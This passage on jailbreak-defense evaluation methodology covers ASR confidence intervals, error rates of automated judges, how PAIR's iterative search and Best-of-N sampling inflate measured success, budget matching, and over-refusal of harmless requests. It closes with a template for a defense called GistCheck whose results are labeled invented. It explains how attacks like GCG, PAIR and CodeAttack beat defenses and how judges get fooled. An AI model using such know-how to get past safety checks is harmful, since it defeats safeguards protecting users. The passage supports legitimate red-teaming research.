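With GCG and handwritten jailbreaks excluded, MixAT's ALO-ASR was 0% on 40 requests and 6.7% on 240. Both results are consistent with a single true rate of around 6% or 7%.

The uncertainty is larger for success rates near 50%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, and they note that papers rarely report such intervals. A ten-point gap between two defenses may therefore be due to chance. If both defenses faced the same requests, a paired test can detect smaller differences, because it uses only the requests on which their outcomes differ.

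These intervals describe uncertainty from the choice of requests. They don't cover variation between runs of an attack, which was large for CAT, or errors by the judge.

### Judge errors and the kind of attack

Two papers compared automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts. Chao and colleagues, in the paper that introduced PAIR, used 100 answers, about half of them jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench team used 200 answers to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones.

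| Judge | PAIR paper: missed | PAIR paper: wrongly flagged | JailbreakBench: missed | JailbreakBench: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 16% | 23% | 9% | 64% |
| Llama Guard | 47% | 7% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 16% | 9% | 10% |
| HarmBench classifier | – | – | 13% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 2 | – | – | 11% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 6% | 12% |

Both teams considered it worse to overstate an attack than to understate it. In a defense paper, it is more cautious to risk overstating the attack, because a judge that misses half of the jailbreaks makes the defense look better than it is.

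If a judge misses a share $m$ of jailbreaks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other answers, a true success rate $A$ appears as

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)A + f(1-A)$$

With the error rates the PAIR paper reports for Llama Guard, a true attack success rate of 40% would be measured as 25%, and no attack could measure above 53%. But PAIR scored 88% on Vicuna with the same judge, so this calculation can't describe how the judge affected that result.

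This is probably because PAIR stops only when the judge accepts an answer, so a missed jailbreak leads to another attempt. False positives can also accumulate over these attempts. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as jailbreaks at random, the chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts would be about 60%. Standard GCG gets one verdict on one final answer. The same judge can therefore raise PAIR's measured success rate relative to GCG's, even if its error rate per answer is identical for both.

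A judge's error rate per answer may also differ between attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models. The answers came from plain requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and GCG with the REINFORCE objective. On Llama-3.1-8B, one judge, JailJudge, ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% for the REINFORCE version, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied by target model. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

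The title overstates how bad judges are in general. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the ordinary refusals that most judges get right, and its harmless group consisted of answers that one judge had already misclassified. The study also includes no defended models, and its classification of PAIR as an attack that doesn't use judge feedback is questionable.

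False positives can inflate the ASR of any attack that samples many answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the ASR by the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful, so it doesn't account for missed jailbreaks. Collecting several flagged answers per request gave more reliable results than stopping at the first. Combining judges didn't solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes.

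Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate by 24 percentage points. A judge might therefore miss more harmful answers when a role-play attack produces them as stories, though the paper doesn't report a comparison between PAIR and GCG.

A defense paper should use one judge to guide the search for attacks and another to score the results. For each attack, people should check a sample of the flagged and unflagged answers produced with the defense running. A single judge error rate for the whole study isn't enough if the main claim is about a difference between attacks.

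### Equal budgets and repeated attempts

Beyer and colleagues compare the computation used by GCG and PAIR by counting forward passes, in which a model processes its input once. They count up to 60 answers each from PAIR's target and attacker, at 500 tokens per answer, for a total of up to 60,000 passes plus the judge's. By this measure, GCG uses only about four times as much computation as PAIR. The comparison is rough because PAIR's attacker may be a larger model and the amount of computation in one pass can vary widely. It would be better to match attacks by total arithmetic operations or by time on a named processor.

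Nasr and colleagues object to restricting the attacker's budget, but a team comparing GCG with PAIR needs to give both attacks the same budget, or the result may only reflect which attack ran longer. The team can meet both requirements by reporting ASR at several budgets, with one matched across attacks and the largest as high as its compute allows.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports Best-of-N attack success rate (ASR) as a curve over the number of samples. On Llama-2-7B trained with CAT, the ASR rose from 17.3% after 1,200 samples to 22.0% after 7,200. For another baseline, RT, it rose from 40.7% to 58.0%. Both curves were nearly flat by the end, which is more informative than the final ASR alone.

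Repeated sampling can break a defense even when the prompt stays the same. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls the success rate with one attempt per request ASR@1 and the rate with up to $N$ attempts ASR@N. If each attempt on request $i$ succeeds independently with probability $\theta_i$, then for $K$ requests the expected value is

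$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

An ASR@1 of 10% can mean that every request has a 10% chance of success, which makes ASR@10 about 65%, or that one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, which keeps ASR@10 at 10%. Only repeated sampling can distinguish these cases. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase comes between small and moderate numbers of samples, so even ten answers per prompt would help.

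A defense paper should try plain requests as many times as it tries the attacks. Otherwise, it could credit an attack with successes that came from asking repeatedly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an attack success rate of 100% under a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% under a stricter model judge, and about 42% by informal human review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed which of two attacks looked stronger.

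An attack's settings also affect its measured success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested each of PAIR's three sets of attacker instructions separately on Mistral-7B. The best set succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A paper that uses only one set therefore tests a weaker attack than a paper that uses all three, even though both report the attack as PAIR.

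### Refusals of harmless requests

A defense that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks only by ASR. They recommend that defense evaluations also report performance on ordinary tasks and the tokens, time and memory the defense adds.

JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and flags a defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This threshold catches only extreme cases. R2D2 would probably pass, even though it refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests in XSTest. The change in refusal rate caused by a defense is more useful than the total rate, since undefended Llama-2 already refused over 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests and undefended Vicuna refused only 9%.

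Each harmless request needs only one answer and no attack, so a team can use a large set. Beyer and colleagues suggest expanding XSTest or using the relevant part of the CoCoNot dataset, which has 1,306 examples. The defense must run with the same settings in this test as in the attack tests. Otherwise, a team could report low ASRs at a strict threshold and few refusals at a lenient one.

### Three sets of rules

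| | JailbreakBench | Pratap and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of attacks | Open to any, labeled by the attacker's access | Attacks that break the defense's assumption, plus a multi-turn attack | Whatever seems most likely to beat the defense, including people |
| Adaptation to the defense | Recommended, but the first results used transferred prompts | None | Required |
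| Budget | Reports queries and tokens | Not matched | Large |
| Judge | Llama-3-70B, which submissions may not use themselves | Llama Guard 3, with people checking a sample | Automated, with people checking all attacks |
| Release | Prompts, answers and settings | Prompts, but no harmful answers | Code, and easy access for human testers |

JailbreakBench's rules make results easy to reproduce and compare by fixing the system prompts, using deterministic answers and limiting answers to 150 tokens by default. However, deterministic answers can't reveal a prompt that works only some of the time. The rules also can't ensure that anyone tries a strong attack, so a defense may look good on the leaderboard just because nobody has tried hard to break it.

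The audit's rules are better for explaining a failure. They include a check that requires no model. A defense that takes a vote needs at least six votes for even a unanimous result to establish, at the usual 95% level, that the true majority is safe. But the audit is a static test, so passing it would be weak evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues' approach gives the strongest evidence that a defense fails, but it can't rank defenses. GistCheck's team needs a common set of attacks to compare it with other defenses, and an attack adapted to GistCheck to support the claim that it is robust.

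Releasing prompts carries some risk. The JailbreakBench team argues that most attack code is already public and that developers can train on the prompts. The team also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication. Withholding harmful answers, as Pratap and colleagues do, reduces the risk but prevents others from checking the judge's verdicts. A reasonable compromise is to publish the verdict for every request and give the answers to researchers who ask for them.

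### If the test set becomes a training target

Developers can train against any fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating even their own adaptive attacks as a target, and say that defenses with near-zero ASRs on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. Beyer and colleagues report that an adversarially trained model also looks more robust when the test requests resemble its training requests.

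A low ASR on a fixed set of attacks doesn't prove that a defense is robust, though a high one does reveal a weakness. A fixed set also lets readers compare defenses under the same conditions, which isn't possible when the attacks are tailored to each defense. The comparison is fair only if each paper states which attacks and requests it used during development. For example, MixAT trains on PAP's rewrites, so its 0% ASR against PAP is weaker evidence of robustness than its 0% against PAIR.

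Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new held-out requests regularly, perhaps every quarter. Benchmarks could update their attacks the same way, keeping a stable core and changing a few others. New test sets make old scores obsolete, so this works only if teams release their defended models and code for others to retest.

### A reporting template

The entries below are for GistCheck, and all its results are invented.

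| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A summary of a harmful prompt mentions the harm |
| Predicted failure | CodeAttack, recorded before testing |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Full description of GistCheck; model parameters for GCG; summary and classifier score for adapted PAIR |
| Target | Exact model version, numerical precision, system prompt, chat template, temperature and answer length |
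| Harmful requests | 200, none used in development |
| Attacks used in development | None |
| Budget | Two processor-hours per request for each search; a curve up to 16 hours for adapted PAIR |
| Repeats | Three runs per attack; ASR@1 and ASR@10 for each final prompt |
| Judges | One guides searches, another scores answers; people check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers per attack, or all if fewer |
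| Harmless requests refused | 4% without GistCheck, 7% with it, on 1,306 requests |
| Added cost | One summary and one classification per prompt |
| Release | Code, prompts, settings and the verdict for every request; answers available to researchers |

The results table gives ASR@1 for the first run of each attack:

| Attack | Undefended | With GistCheck | 95% interval with GistCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
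| Plain requests | 3% | 1% | 0–4% |
| GCG | 45% | 4% | 2–8% |
| CodeAttack | 40% | 32% | 26–39% |
| PAIR | 60% | 25% | 20–31% |
| Base64 | 15% | 12% | 8–17% |
| ActorBreaker | 55% | 50% | 43–57% |
| PAIR adapted to GistCheck | 70% | 65% | 58–71% |
| At least one attack (ALO-ASR) | 82% | 75% | 69–80% |
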